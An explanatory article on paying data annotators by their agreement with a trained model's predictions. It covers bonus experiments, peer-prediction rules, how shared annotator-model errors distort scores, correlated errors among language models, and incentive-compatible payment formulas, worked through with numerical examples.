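# Paying crowd annotators by their agreement with a trained model: shared errors, circular evaluation and the alternatives

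## Paying annotators when the correct answer is unknown

Data annotation is the work of labeling or judging items such as texts, images or pairs of chatbot answers. Developers use the results to train and test machine-learning models. Annotators often find this work through online platforms, where companies and researchers (the "requesters") post tasks and set the pay. Many requesters tie a bonus, a rating or further work to the quality of the labels. A requester who already knew the correct label of every item, its ground truth, would have no reason to buy labels, so requesters have to compare each label with a reference answer that stands in for the truth. A trained model's prediction is a cheap reference answer, but annotators who earn more by agreeing with a model have a reason to repeat its mistakes.

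A newspaper that wants software to hide toxic comments on its website might need several thousand comments that people have marked "toxic" or "not toxic" to train the filter. It posts the job on a platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where workers pick small tasks at a stated price. The newspaper is paying annotators to read each comment and judge, for example, whether a remark about "those people" is an insult or a reference to the town council. But it receives only a click, which looks the same whether the annotator spent twenty seconds on the comment or none. If nine comments in ten are harmless, an annotator who marks everything "not toxic" without reading will be right 90% of the time, but the labels will be useless for finding the toxic comments.

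Labelling platforms monitor how fast annotators work. Toloka's *How to check Tolokers* (2023), a guide for requesters on its platform, recommends suspending people who repeatedly submit work faster than anyone could do it properly. But time on the page is a poor measure of attention, since an annotator can leave the page open and do something else. When annotators receive a flat fee per comment, careless ones earn more per hour because they get through more comments.

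In *Making Better Use of the Crowd*, a survey of crowdsourcing research, Vaughan (2018) says that labels are noisy because workers are imperfect or lack the motivation to put in much effort. Better incentives can address low motivation, but they can do little for an annotator who has never come across a particular slur.

### When a bonus buys better work

*Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015) tested bonuses for good work in randomised experiments on Mechanical Turk. In the first, 1,000 workers accepted $0.50 to proofread an article of 500 to 700 words containing 20 inserted typos. Some were then told they would get another $1 if they found 75% of the typos that other workers found, some were told they would get the extra $1 regardless, and a control group was told nothing about a bonus. Workers offered the conditional bonus found 1.3 more typos on average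 than the control group. The unconditional bonus produced the same gain but cost $1.50 per worker in total pay, compared with about $0.97 for the conditional bonus.

Oddly, a gift of a dollar improved proofreading. Ho and colleagues favour the explanation that even fixed pay on Mechanical Turk depends on the requester accepting the work. A worker whose submission is rejected loses the fee and gets a lower approval rating, and other requesters may admit only workers rated above, say, 97%. To test this explanation, the researchers guaranteed the base payment to half of the workers, provided they found at least one typo. Among workers who were not offered a bonus, the guarantee lowered the average number of typos found by 1.5, slightly more than the bonus had raised it. The newspaper's flat fee would therefore buy some care as long as annotators believe that somebody might check their work.

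The size of the bonus mattered more than the exact target. In a follow-up that offered $0.05, $0.50 or $1, workers found 1.4 more typos for each extra dollar offered, and the five-cent bonus had almost no effect. Ho and colleagues think this explains why an earlier study by Shaw and colleagues, which offered three-cent bonuses on a thirty-cent task, found so little effect. Targets of 25% and 75% of the typos that others found worked about equally well, though the result for 25% was statistically weaker. A target of 100% brought no clear gain, perhaps because some workers gave up. Workers also found 1.9 more typos when the target was worded as "25%" of the typos than as "5 typos", although the two targets were nearly the same in a text with 20 typos. Workers did not know the total and may have aimed high to be safe.

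Bonuses also helped in a task where workers judged whether each of 20 pairs of images was identical, but they failed in two others. In handwriting recognition, 220 workers transcribed two images of text, and the bonus group could earn $1 for getting 90% of the words right on one of them, without knowing which. The control group's accuracy was already 95.2%, so there was little to gain. Even on the harder image, the bonus group scored only 93.5%, against 92.3% for the control group. The failure in audio transcription is more informative because there was plenty of room for improvement. When 400 workers transcribed ten short clips of speakers with heavy accents, the control group got only 75.4% of the words right, but bonuses with targets of 80%, 85% and 90% did not improve accuracy significantly.

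Ho and colleagues explain the pattern by what they call effort-responsiveness, meaning that a bonus can improve the work only if trying harder improves it. Using time as a rough proxy for effort, they found that each extra minute was associated with 0.42 more typos found in the proofreading task and 0.17 more correct answers on the image pairs. For handwriting and audio, time and quality showed no significant relation. Someone who cannot make out a word in an unfamiliar accent may still not make it out on the fifth hearing. As the researchers acknowledge, the evidence is a correlation across four tasks. All four also had objectively correct answers, which toxicity judgments often lack. The distinction still applies well enough to toxicity, since an annotator can catch more veiled insults by reading the whole thread but will not learn an unfamiliar dialect by spending a few more minutes.

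It therefore makes sense to run a small pilot at fixed pay and plot quality against time before paying bonuses. The newspaper would need correct answers for the pilot comments to measure quality.

A simple model ties these findings together. Ho and colleagues assume that a worker chooses the quality of work *q* that maximises

*p* × Pr(base | *q*) + *b* × Pr(bonus | *q*) − *c*(*q*),

where *p* is the base payment, *b* the bonus and *c*(*q*) the cost of producing work of that quality. The probabilities are the worker's own guesses about what the requester will accept and reward. If the only choice is between careful and careless work, a bonus changes behaviour under two conditions. Care must cost more than it adds to the expected base payment, or the worker would be careful anyway. And it must cost less than it adds to the expected base payment and bonus together.

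The bonus needed to encourage careful work depends on how well the scoring distinguishes it from careless work, as some invented figures show. Suppose the newspaper pays five cents a comment, careful reading takes time the annotator values at two cents, and care raises the chance of acceptance from 90% to 98%. Care then adds only 0.4 cents to expected pay, so the annotator clicks without reading. Now add a five-cent bonus that careful work earns 80% of the time and careless work 30%. Care adds a further 2.5 cents, which makes reading worthwhile. If cruder scoring gave careless work the bonus 75% of the time, the newspaper would have to offer a bonus of more than 32 cents on a five-cent task to get the same care. Ho and colleagues could check how well their comparison worked because they had planted the typos themselves.

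### Four reference answers

The newspaper could compare a label with four things. The first is the known answer to a gold item, a comment mixed in with the rest so that annotators cannot tell it apart. Toloka's guide recommends that gold items make up at least 1% of the tasks. The second is an expert's label. An expert, perhaps an experienced moderator, can label some of the comments that annotators have already handled. The third is the labels that other annotators give the same comment. The fourth is the prediction of a trained model, which is then called the reference model. A model-based reward is any bonus, rating or continued access to work that depends on agreeing with the reference model.

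| Reference answer | Cost | Coverage | Independence from the model being built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold items | Someone must establish each answer, and annotators spend paid time on solved items | Only the planted items | High, if nobody used the model to produce the answers |
| Experts | Highest per label | Whatever sample the requester can afford | High, if the experts do not see the model's prediction |
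| Other annotators | At least one extra label per item | Every item, once others have labelled it | Usually good, but weaker if annotators lean on model suggestions |
| Trained model | Close to nothing per item | Every item, immediately | Low if the model learned from the same labels or is an earlier version of the one being built |

Gold items and experts overlap, since experts often supply the gold answers. *Quality control*, part of the documentation for the annotation tool Potato, defines gold standards as items that experts have labelled. Gold items score an annotator on planted items, while expert review scores a piece of ordinary work. Gold items and experts are both scarce, which makes the scores unreliable. Jung and Lease (2015) point out in *Modeling Temporal Crowd Work Quality with Limited Supervision* that having fewer gold questions makes the estimate of a worker's accuracy more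 uncertain. If an annotator labels 200 comments and 1% of them are gold items, the score rests on two items and can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

Comparing annotators with each other avoids the need for known answers. In an example from Toloka's guide, five people label the same item, and the platform treats an answer as correct if three or more choose it. Requesters can then use each person's rate of matching answers to set skill levels, control access to tasks and give rewards. Jung and Lease object that this comparison, unlike expert gold labels, offers no protection when the whole crowd shares a bias or when workers collude. The comparison is also delayed, because annotators label the same item at different times and will not wait for one another.

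Using a model is tempting because it avoids the delay and the expense. The last column of the table shows its weakness. If the newspaper scores annotators against its current filter and then trains the next filter on their labels, the next filter can inherit the current one's blind spots. The other references can also lose their independence, but less noticeably. Labelbox, which sells annotation software, warns that labels filled in beforehand by a model save time but can introduce bias, and it lets customers require labelling from scratch. If five annotators each accept the same suggested label, their labels count the model's prediction five times.

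### Scoring annotators against each other

Peer prediction is a family of payment rules that pay an annotator according to how their report compares with other people's. Designers choose the payments so that honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that if everyone else reports honestly, no one gains by doing otherwise. The simplest version pays for a match. In *Sequential Peer Prediction*, Liu and Chen (2017) study two-answer tasks in which effort raises the chance of a correct label. If two annotators are each right with probability *p* and their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², because they match when both are right and when both are wrong. Two careful annotators who are each right 80% of the time therefore agree on 68% of comments. If one starts to guess at random, agreement falls to 50%, so each has a reason to read carefully as long as the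 other does.

The proviso matters because annotators can also agree without doing the work. If everyone marks every comment "not toxic", they agree 100% of the time, and anyone who starts reading and marks a comment "toxic" loses the bonus for it. This is also an equilibrium, and it pays more than honest work. Liu and Chen therefore build on a rule by Dasgupta and Ghosh, which pays for agreement on a shared item and subtracts the agreement one would expect from how often each annotator uses each label on other items. If everyone always gives the same answer, expected agreement is also 100%, and the score is zero. With one comment in ten toxic and annotators right 80% of the time, honest work averages about 0.065 per comment, which is 68% actual agreement minus 61.5% expected. Always giving the same answer is still an equilibrium, because a lone careful reader among people who never vary their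 answer also averages zero, but it now pays less than honest work. In another equilibrium, which pays as much as honest work, everyone does the work and then reports the opposite of what they think.

That calculation assumes that the two labellers' mistakes are unconnected, or "conditionally independent". This means that once the true label is fixed, knowing that one labeller is wrong does not change the odds that the other is wrong. Two good annotators can meet this condition and still agree often because both are responding to the same comment, which is the kind of agreement a requester wants to pay for.

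If two annotators label 100 toxic comments, each misses 20, and their errors are conditionally independent, they should both miss 4, both catch 64 and disagree on 32. They then agree on 68, and Liu and Chen show that a requester who sees only this agreement rate can infer an accuracy of 80%. If 15 of the comments instead contain a coded insult that neither annotator recognises, and each misses 5 others with no overlap, each is still 80% accurate. But they now agree on 90 comments, and the same calculation gives an accuracy of about 95%. When one is wrong, the other is wrong three times in four instead of one time in five. The requester sees only that their labels match, and so pays both of them for their 15 shared mistakes.

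Annotators' mistakes can be correlated because they share a background, read the same ambiguous instructions, or talk to each other. Vaughan's survey describes crowdworkers as members of a rich communication network. Some payment rules compare each annotator with a model trained on other annotators' labels instead of with a single peer, but they still assume that the annotator's mistakes are independent of the model's.

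### What labelling companies disclose

There is little public evidence that companies compute pay from agreement with a model. They do document automated checking of annotators' work, which is now common enough to be a selling point.

The fullest account is Toloka's *LLM QA*, an undated company post about a system in which a large language model, with tools such as a web browser and a code interpreter, checks every submission. It judges one quality criterion at a time against the project's guidelines and returns "Pass", "Fail" or "Unable to verify". Toloka tested the system on more than 300 real submissions from over 20 projects, weighted towards hard cases, and treated its senior reviewers' verdicts as correct. The reviewers agreed with 92.2% of the system's passes but only 75.6% of its fails. The system also missed about a fifth of the submissions that the reviewers failed.

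Toloka defends the trade-off by arguing that letting bad work through is worse than sending good work to a human for a second look. That is reasonable if a human does look again, but the same error rate would be hard to defend as a basis for docking pay. The post presents the verdicts as coaching, with questions that steer annotators towards their own errors, and does not tie pay to the verdicts.

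However, a model's verdict can matter to annotators even when no bonus depends on it. Toloka says that on its newer platform, language-model checks evaluate each task and automatically return failing work for revision until it meets the requester's standard. An annotator therefore has to satisfy the model to finish a task. Toloka's *Quality loop* describes using scores from automated "quality agents" in retraining experts. For a task as simple as the newspaper's, checking whether a label follows the guidelines is hardly different from predicting the label and comparing, so these systems come close to a model-based reward even where the verdict doesn't affect pay.

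Other vendors sell tools that could be used to rate annotators with a model. Labelbox offers an "AI critic", a language model that scores labels and explains what is good or bad about them. SuperAnnotate's *From Self-QA to LLMs* shows customers how to filter annotators by the average of a score stored with their items, and also recommends language models as automated judges of quality. A customer who stored the judge's score in this way would have a model-based rating for every annotator. The vendors do not disclose whether customers do this or base pay on the ratings.

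Other companies still have people do the scoring, at least officially. micro1's guide for its workers, *How quality works*, describes quality scores based on peer reviews, with possible further checks by operations staff and the client. In 科技迷M's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), a worker at Mercor, which recruits professionals to produce training data, said that each of her tasks took hours and then went to other workers for review. She also had to install monitoring software before starting.

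Automated decisions about pay are easiest to document in monitoring of that kind. Popular AI (2026) reported in *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* that Outlier, Scale AI's platform, issued a notice in August 2026 under which automated detections from screen captures can lead to suspension or withheld payment, in severe cases after a single capture. The privacy group noyb filed five complaints about the platform's data collection that October; Scale AI rejects the allegations. The screen captures record how people behave while they work and don't measure whether their labels agree with a model's.

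Workers also complain about opaque evaluation, alongside money worries and a lack of benefits. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 US data workers and 15 interviews. It lists "unclear evaluation metrics" as one way workers lack control over their jobs. Its executive summary reports that 87% regularly receive tasks they are not adequately trained for, and that more than half of those given a time estimate per task often find it too short for accurate work. The summary does not mention scoring by a model.

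## What agreement with a model measures

We assume for now that annotators are honest, meaning that they read every comment and report what they think, whatever the bonus rewards. The newspaper compares their labels with the predictions of its current filter and records the percentage that match. How much the newspaper can learn about an annotator from this score depends on how often the filter is right and on whether the annotator and the filter mislabel the same comments.

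### When the errors are independent

Let *p* be the probability that the annotator labels a comment correctly, and *q* the probability that the filter does. If there are only two possible labels, and the annotator's being right on a comment says nothing about whether the filter is right on it, the earlier formula for two equally good annotators becomes

agreement = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

This equals (1 − *q*) + (2*q* − 1)*p*, so each extra point of annotator accuracy adds 2*q* − 1 points to the score. That number is positive whenever *q* is above one half, which means even a mediocre filter ranks annotators correctly. If the filter is right on only 60% of comments, an annotator who is right 90% of the time scores 58% on average, and one who is right 70% of the time scores 54%.

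A mediocre filter shrinks a 20-point difference in accuracy between two annotators to a 4-point difference in score, which is hard to distinguish from noise. Each annotator would have to label about 1,230 comments for that gap to be twice its standard error. With a filter that is right 90% of the time, the same two people score 82% and 66%, and about 60 comments each are enough.

Even then, the score is not the annotator's accuracy. A perfect annotator scores exactly *q*, so if a newspaper set a bonus target of 95% agreement with a 90% accurate filter, nobody could reach it by labelling every item correctly. The newspaper has to know *q* to convert scores into accuracies, and it needs some true labels to find *q*.

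The same threshold of one half appears in the related problem of choosing among forecasters when nobody learns the outcomes. Liu and Helmbold (2019), in *Online Learning Using Only Peer Prediction*, score each forecaster against a reference answer that is wrong at a fixed rate below 50%. They show that a standard learning algorithm can do almost as well as the best forecaster if the scores are adjusted for this error rate. They warn that without an adjustment, checking forecasts against the majority opinion may select the forecasters who predict that opinion most often.

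Their warning applies to the newspaper because most comments are harmless. If nine comments in ten are harmless, an annotator and a filter that both answer "not toxic" to everything are each right 90% of the time. The formula predicts 82% agreement, but they agree on every comment. Their errors are conditionally independent in the sense defined earlier, since neither answer varies once the true label is fixed. The formula fails because both are always right on harmless comments and always wrong on toxic ones. It requires at least one of the two labellers to be equally accurate on both kinds of comment.

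Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule deals with this case by subtracting the agreement expected by chance. In *Incentives for Federated Learning*, Liu and Wei (2020) study paying people who contribute trained models with such a score. They prove that the more accurate model gets a higher expected score if the two labels are equally common, errors are conditionally independent, and the model and its reference are both informative about the truth.

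Under conditional independence, the corrected score is proportional to 1 minus the share of toxic comments the annotator misses, minus the share of harmless comments the annotator flags. It therefore doesn't rank annotators by plain accuracy when one label is more common than the other. Someone who always answers "not toxic" gets zero, which is less than an annotator who is right on 80% of each kind. If fewer than 20% of comments are toxic, the person who always answers "not toxic" is still right more often overall. A newspaper looking for toxic comments should prefer the corrected score's ranking.

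### When annotator and model make the same mistakes

Chance correction cannot help if annotator and filter stumble over the same comments for the same reason. Let *c* be the covariance between "the annotator is right" and "the model is right", which is the probability that both are right minus *pq*. The probability that both are right is then *pq* + *c*. The probability that both are wrong is (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) + *c*, because with *p* and *q* fixed, every extra comment on which both succeed leaves one more on which both fail. Adding the two gives

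agreement = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) + 2*c*.

Suppose the filter labels 900 of 1,000 comments correctly and mislabels the other 100, which all contain a coded insult it has never learned. Annotator A knows the insult and labels 98% of each group correctly. Annotator B correctly labels 96% of the ordinary comments but only 5 of the 100 coded ones.

| | Right on ordinary comments (of 900) | Right on coded comments (of 100) | Accuracy | Matches with the filter | Score |
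|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator A | 882 | 98 | 98.0% | 882 + 2 | 88.4% |
| Annotator B | 864 | 5 | 86.9% | 864 + 95 | 95.9% |
| Perfect annotator | 900 | 100 | 100% | 900 + 0 | 90.0% |

The filter is right on the ordinary comments and wrong on the coded ones, so every match on a coded comment is a mistake. B matches the filter on 95 coded comments and A on 2, so B scores higher than A, and even higher than an annotator who makes no mistakes.

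A is equally accurate on both kinds of comment, so A's covariance with the filter is zero and the simple formula gives A's score exactly. B's covariance is about 0.082, which adds 16.4 points to the 79.5% that B would score if the errors were independent. A's 11.1-point lead in accuracy adds only 8.9 points to A's score, so B scores 7.5 points higher.

More data will not correct this. If the newspaper collects another 100,000 labels on the same mix of comments, the two scores will settle closer to 88.4% and 95.9%, and the newspaper will become more confident that B is the better annotator.

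The one warning sign is a score above the filter's own accuracy, which nobody can be expected to get if errors are independent. A score of 95.9% against a filter known to be right 90% of the time is therefore suspicious. But shared errors don't always push the score above that limit. An annotator who gets 85% of the ordinary comments and 5 of the coded ones right scores 86%, which the simple formula converts to an accuracy of 95%, although the true figure is 77%.

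B has done nothing dishonest here. B reads carefully and doesn't know the insult.

### Weighting the model by its estimated reliability

A requester can treat the model as one more fallible labeller, rather than as an answer key, and estimate how far to trust it. *CROWDLAB* (Goh, Tkachenko and Mueller, 2022) describes a method for doing this. It takes any classifier and a dataset in which at least some items have labels from several people. It produces a best-guess "consensus" label for each item, a confidence in that label and a rating for each annotator.

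The classifier's predictions are held out, meaning each item's prediction comes from a copy of the classifier trained without that item. Otherwise the classifier could memorise an annotator's label and then appear to confirm it.

CROWDLAB then takes a weighted average of the classifier's probabilities and the annotators' labels. Each weight is 1 minus the ratio of a labeller's apparent error rate to that of a baseline that always gives the most common label. An annotator's apparent error rate is how often they disagree with other annotators on shared items. The classifier's is how often it disagrees with the majority vote on items that several people have labelled. Goh and colleagues also multiply the classifier's weight by the square root of the average number of labels per item.

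Suppose the baseline disagrees with the majority on 10% of comments. An annotator who disagrees with colleagues on 3% gets a weight of 0.7. A classifier that disagrees with the majority on 5% gets 0.5, or about 0.71 after the adjustment if comments have two labels on average. If this annotator is the only one to label a comment and marks it "toxic", CROWDLAB converts the label to a probability equal to the average rate at which annotators match the majority, for example 95%. If the classifier puts the chance of toxicity at 20%, the weighted average is about 57%, so the consensus label is "toxic" with low confidence.

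An annotator's rating combines the average probability that these estimates assign to their labels with how often those labels match the consensus on items that several people labelled. If two annotators disagree with the consensus equally often, the one whose disagreeing labels get higher probabilities from the classifier tends to get the higher rating.

Goh and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small images that many people had sorted into ten categories, and treated the original dataset's labels as correct. To make the test harder, they started with the 25 least accurate annotators and kept adding the next least accurate until every image had at least one label, which took 511 people. Each method then ranked the majority-vote labels from most to least suspicious.

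With the weaker of two classifiers, the 100 labels that CROWDLAB ranked as most suspicious were wrong 17.8 times as often as labels in a random sample. The figure was 6.3 for ranking by annotators' agreement alone and 13.3 for Dawid-Skene, a classic method that infers each annotator's error rates from the labels alone. The classifier's predictions alone did slightly better than CROWDLAB, at 19.2, but CROWDLAB beat every other method among the top 300 and the top 500. The researchers also report that CROWDLAB did best overall at rating annotators, judged by how well the ratings matched the order of the annotators' true accuracies.

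These gains are real, and they were measured in a setting where the original labels could reveal the annotators' mistakes afterwards. CROWDLAB computes its weights without such labels, entirely from agreement among annotators and between the classifier and the majority, so a mistake they all share counts as evidence of reliability.

If the newspaper hires one annotator like A and nine like B, and their errors are otherwise independent, any two B's agree on about 92% of comments, while A agrees with each B on about 85%. A is the most accurate annotator but gets the lowest weight. Holding out the comments being scored from the classifier's training data doesn't help, because the classifier can still learn to miss the coded insult from other comments in which the B's missed it.

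### Are the models accurate enough?

Models overtook crowd workers at simple sorting of text some time ago. Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli reported in *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (2023) that, judged against trained annotators' labels, ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate on average than Mechanical Turk workers at tasks such as identifying the topic or stance of tweets and news articles. Models have improved a great deal since, so for a job like the newspaper's, *q* is probably well above one half and the covariance is the bigger worry.

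When a task needs expert judgment, *q* itself can be the problem. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Ten researchers scored 135 model-written proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers per proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points above the other.

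Researchers outside that discussion favoured the same proposal in their scores 77% of the time, which Baig and colleagues use as their estimate of expert accuracy. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, chose it 60% of the time, but only 48% at its low reasoning setting. The other models' rates were as low as about 41%, and none of them was reliably different from a coin flip.

A reference model that is right 60% of the time, like the mediocre filter described earlier, could rank human reviewers of such proposals if their errors were independent of the model's and each reviewer made more than a thousand judgments. If the model is right less than half the time, the ranking reverses. Against a model that is right 41% of the time, a perfect reviewer would score 41% and one who guessed at random would score 50%. With only 92 pairs, however, the standard error is about five points, so a result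 somewhat under 50% may be due to chance.

The models' errors on *TASTE* also follow patterns that a person could share. Swapping the order of two proposals moved models' stated preferences by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much credit to proposals that closely answered the question they were written for, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. A human reviewer who also gave too much credit for a direct answer would score well on agreement with these models.

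The human standard is also unreliable. Before discussion and filtering, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, and the 77% measures agreement between people whose judgments nobody has checked against how the research turned out. A commenter on *TASTE* at the forum LessWrong objected that neither side gave a considered opinion, because the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and Fable 5 used little text for its reasoning and had no web search. That is a fair objection to treating the result as a limit on what models can do, but a requester who pays for ten-minute judgments is buying this kind of opinion.

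Models do much better at a related task. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems on which they could design experiments, see the results and try again. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The models could use results to correct bad guesses, whereas a judge of written proposals gets no such feedback. General ability is therefore a poor guide to *q*, and a requester has to measure *q* on the kind of item that annotators will label.

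### Would a second model catch the first one's mistakes?

Adding another model, preferably from a different company, or taking a vote among several models can compensate for one model's systematic errors only to the extent that the models fail on different items.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against the 33% expected if they picked wrong options at random. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company, architecture and size, so using two of the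 most accurate models may not avoid the problem.

They also used some models' answers as the key for scoring the rest, which repeats the case of A and B with models in place of annotators. This overrated models less accurate than the one supplying the key, because shared mistakes counted as correct. More accurate models were underrated, because their right answers counted as wrong wherever the key was wrong. The overrating was often largest for models from the same company as the one supplying the key.

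A majority vote can even be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of them.

Confidence also doesn't reliably reveal shared mistakes. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT and Claude models partly shared their wrong answers on 46 hard science questions and were confident in those answers, though the sample is too small to show how common this is.

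With yes/no labels, two labellers who are both wrong always give the same answer, so the important quantity is how often they are wrong on the same item. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured this directly by having 15 open models from five families judge whether claims were true. They split the rate at which two models accept the same false claim into two parts that add together, the product of the models' error rates and a term for the correlation between their errors. This is the same split as (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) + *c*, applied to false claims only.

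Correlation accounted for only about half of the shared errors, so lowering it modestly by pairing models from different families did little to reduce them. For this comparison, the researchers read each model's verdict from its internal activity, using simple classifiers called probes. Pairing across families lowered the correlation between the models' errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of probe, the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. A less accurate partner could cancel out the benefit of lower correlation. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, which is a good reason to test the particular pair one plans to use.

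All these studies compare models with other models. An annotator who grew up with a piece of slang may make quite different mistakes from any model, and the overlap between human and model mistakes has to be measured separately for each job. The results apply most directly to annotators who take their answers from a chatbot.

Gorbett and colleagues also show how to find some shared errors without knowing any true labels. They pair each claim with its opposite, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If two models both accept both claims, they share a mistake, whichever claim is true. Counting these cases gives a guaranteed minimum for the rate of shared error, but it catches only labellers who contradict themselves. An annotator and a filter that both take the coded insult for small talk would call the comment harmless and deny that it was toxic, so the check would miss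 their shared error.

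## Payment rules that train the reference model on other annotators' labels

Annotators who know their pay depends on a model may change how carefully they read and what they report. If their own labels helped train the model, the newspaper would partly be checking their work against itself. Several researchers have designed payment rules that avoid this by training the reference model only on other people's labels. They prove that, under certain assumptions, an annotator then earns the most by working carefully and reporting honestly. These proofs are the best theoretical argument for model-based rewards.

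### Paying for precision

Toxicity is partly a matter of degree, so suppose the newspaper asks annotators to rate each comment's severity from 0 to 100. It then fits a regression, a formula that predicts the rating from features of the comment such as its words. Cai, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou (2015), in *Optimum Statistical Estimation with Strategic Data Sources*, propose paying annotator *i*

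*c*ᵢ − *d*ᵢ (*y*ᵢ − *f*₋ᵢ(*x*ᵢ))²,

where *y*ᵢ is the annotator's rating of comment *x*ᵢ and *f*₋ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) is the prediction of a model fitted without that rating. The annotator starts with a fixed sum *c*ᵢ and loses *d*ᵢ for every squared point of distance from the prediction.

Cai and colleagues assume that a rating equals the true severity plus a random error. The error averages zero, is independent of other annotators' errors and shrinks with effort. Annotators choose only how much effort to put in.

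If *u* is the annotator's error and *v* is the model's, the gap between rating and prediction is *u* − *v*, and its expected square is E(*u*²) + E(*v*²) − 2E(*uv*). The last term is zero because *u* averages zero and is independent of *v*. The expected penalty is therefore *d*ᵢ times the sum of the variance of the annotator's error and the expected squared error of a model trained on other people's ratings. The annotator's effort affects only the variance.

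The newspaper sets *d*ᵢ so that, at the level of effort it wants, one more cent's worth of effort lowers the expected penalty by one cent. Suppose, for example, that effort worth *e* cents gives an error variance of 100/*e*, and that the newspaper wants 4 cents' worth. It should then set *d*ᵢ to 0.16 cents per squared point. Four cents of effort brings the variance down to 25 and the expected penalty to 4 cents. Halving the effort would save 2 cents but add 4 cents to the expected penalty, while doubling it would cost another 4 cents and reduce the expected penalty by only 2.

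The fixed sum *c*ᵢ then makes the job just worth taking. If the model's expected squared error is 9 when everyone makes the intended effort, that error reduces the annotator's average pay by another 1.44 cents. A *c*ᵢ of 9.44 cents therefore leaves average pay of 4 cents, which exactly compensates the annotator for the effort.

If the other annotators become careless and the model's squared error rises to 34, this annotator's average pay falls to zero. They would regret taking the job, but 4 cents' worth of effort would still be their best choice, because the model's error reduces their pay by the same amount however carefully they read. This level of effort is a dominant strategy, meaning that it is best whatever anyone else does. Under the simple matching rule described earlier, careful reading was worth the effort only if other people read carefully too.

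Cai and colleagues also prove that this rule keeps the combined total of model error and payments as low as it would be if the newspaper could watch the annotators and dictate their effort. But the newspaper must know how each annotator's accuracy depends on effort. A pilot could estimate the average relationship, but could hardly do so separately for every unfamiliar annotator on a crowdsourcing platform.

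The rule can also produce negative pay. In the example, an annotator would owe the newspaper money for any rating more than about 7.7 points from the prediction. If errors follow a normal distribution, that would happen with nearly one rating in five. A larger *c*ᵢ would make negative pay rarer, but the newspaper would then pay more than the effort is worth.

### Correcting for annotators' mistakes

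Liu and Chen (2017), in *Machine-Learning Aided Peer Prediction*, designed a payment rule for yes/no labels that also deals with lying. Annotators form a possibly mistaken opinion of each comment, then decide whether to report that opinion honestly. The rule needs only one label for most comments, whereas ordinary peer prediction needs at least two for each.

To score annotator *i*, the newspaper sets aside *i*'s labels and estimates how often the other annotators make mistakes. Let *r*₊ be the share of toxic comments that they mark "not toxic", and *r*₋ the share of harmless comments that they mark "toxic". Liu and Chen assume that these rates are the same for everyone, that errors are conditionally independent, and that the newspaper knows what share of all comments is toxic. The newspaper has two annotators label each comment in a small random sample. The share of pairs that match and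 the share of labels that are "toxic" give two equations for *r*₊ and *r*₋.

Suppose 40% of the comments are toxic, perhaps because the newspaper sends out only comments that readers have complained about, and the true error rates are 10% and 20%. Annotators will then mark 48% of comments "toxic", and pairs of annotators will agree on 73.6%. Error rates of 10% and 20% fit these figures, but so do 94% and 76%, which would describe people who usually report the opposite of the truth. If the other annotators are honest and better than guessing, their two error rates must add up to less than 100%, which rules out the higher pair.

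The newspaper next trains a classifier on the other annotators' labels. Training means looking for the classifier with the lowest average loss, a number that grows as predictions fit the labels less well. Because some labels are wrong, Liu and Chen use a corrected loss that Natarajan and colleagues had developed for noisy data. For a prediction *t* and a reported label *y*, it is

[(1 − *r*(−*y*)) × ℓ(*t*, *y*) − *r*(*y*) × ℓ(*t*, −*y*)] / (1 − *r*₊ − *r*₋).

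Here ℓ is the ordinary loss, −*y* is the opposite label, and *r*(*y*) is the annotators' error rate on comments whose true label is *y*. The corrected loss, averaged over the annotators' mistakes, equals the ordinary loss measured against the true label. With enough labels, the classifier therefore approaches the one the newspaper would have got from error-free labels.

Finally, the newspaper pays annotator *i* the negative of the corrected loss for each label, and can add a fixed amount to keep the total above zero. The simplest ordinary loss, called 0-1 loss, is 0 when prediction and label match and 1 when they differ. With error rates of 10% and 20%, the denominator is 0.7, and the payments are:

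| Annotator's label | Classifier agrees | Classifier disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| "Toxic" | +0.143 | −1.143 |
| "Not toxic" | +0.286 | −1.286 |

A "toxic" label that matches, for example, earns 0.1/0.7, and one that doesn't match costs (1 − 0.2)/0.7.

These amounts offset honest mistakes. When the classifier correctly labels a comment toxic, an honest annotator earns 0.143 nine times in ten and loses 1.286 the tenth time, which averages zero. When it correctly labels a comment harmless, the annotator earns 0.286 eight times in ten and loses 1.143 the other two times, which also averages zero. Annotators therefore don't earn less for getting more of the kind of comment that people find harder. If the classifier is wrong, an honest annotator averages −1 on either kind.

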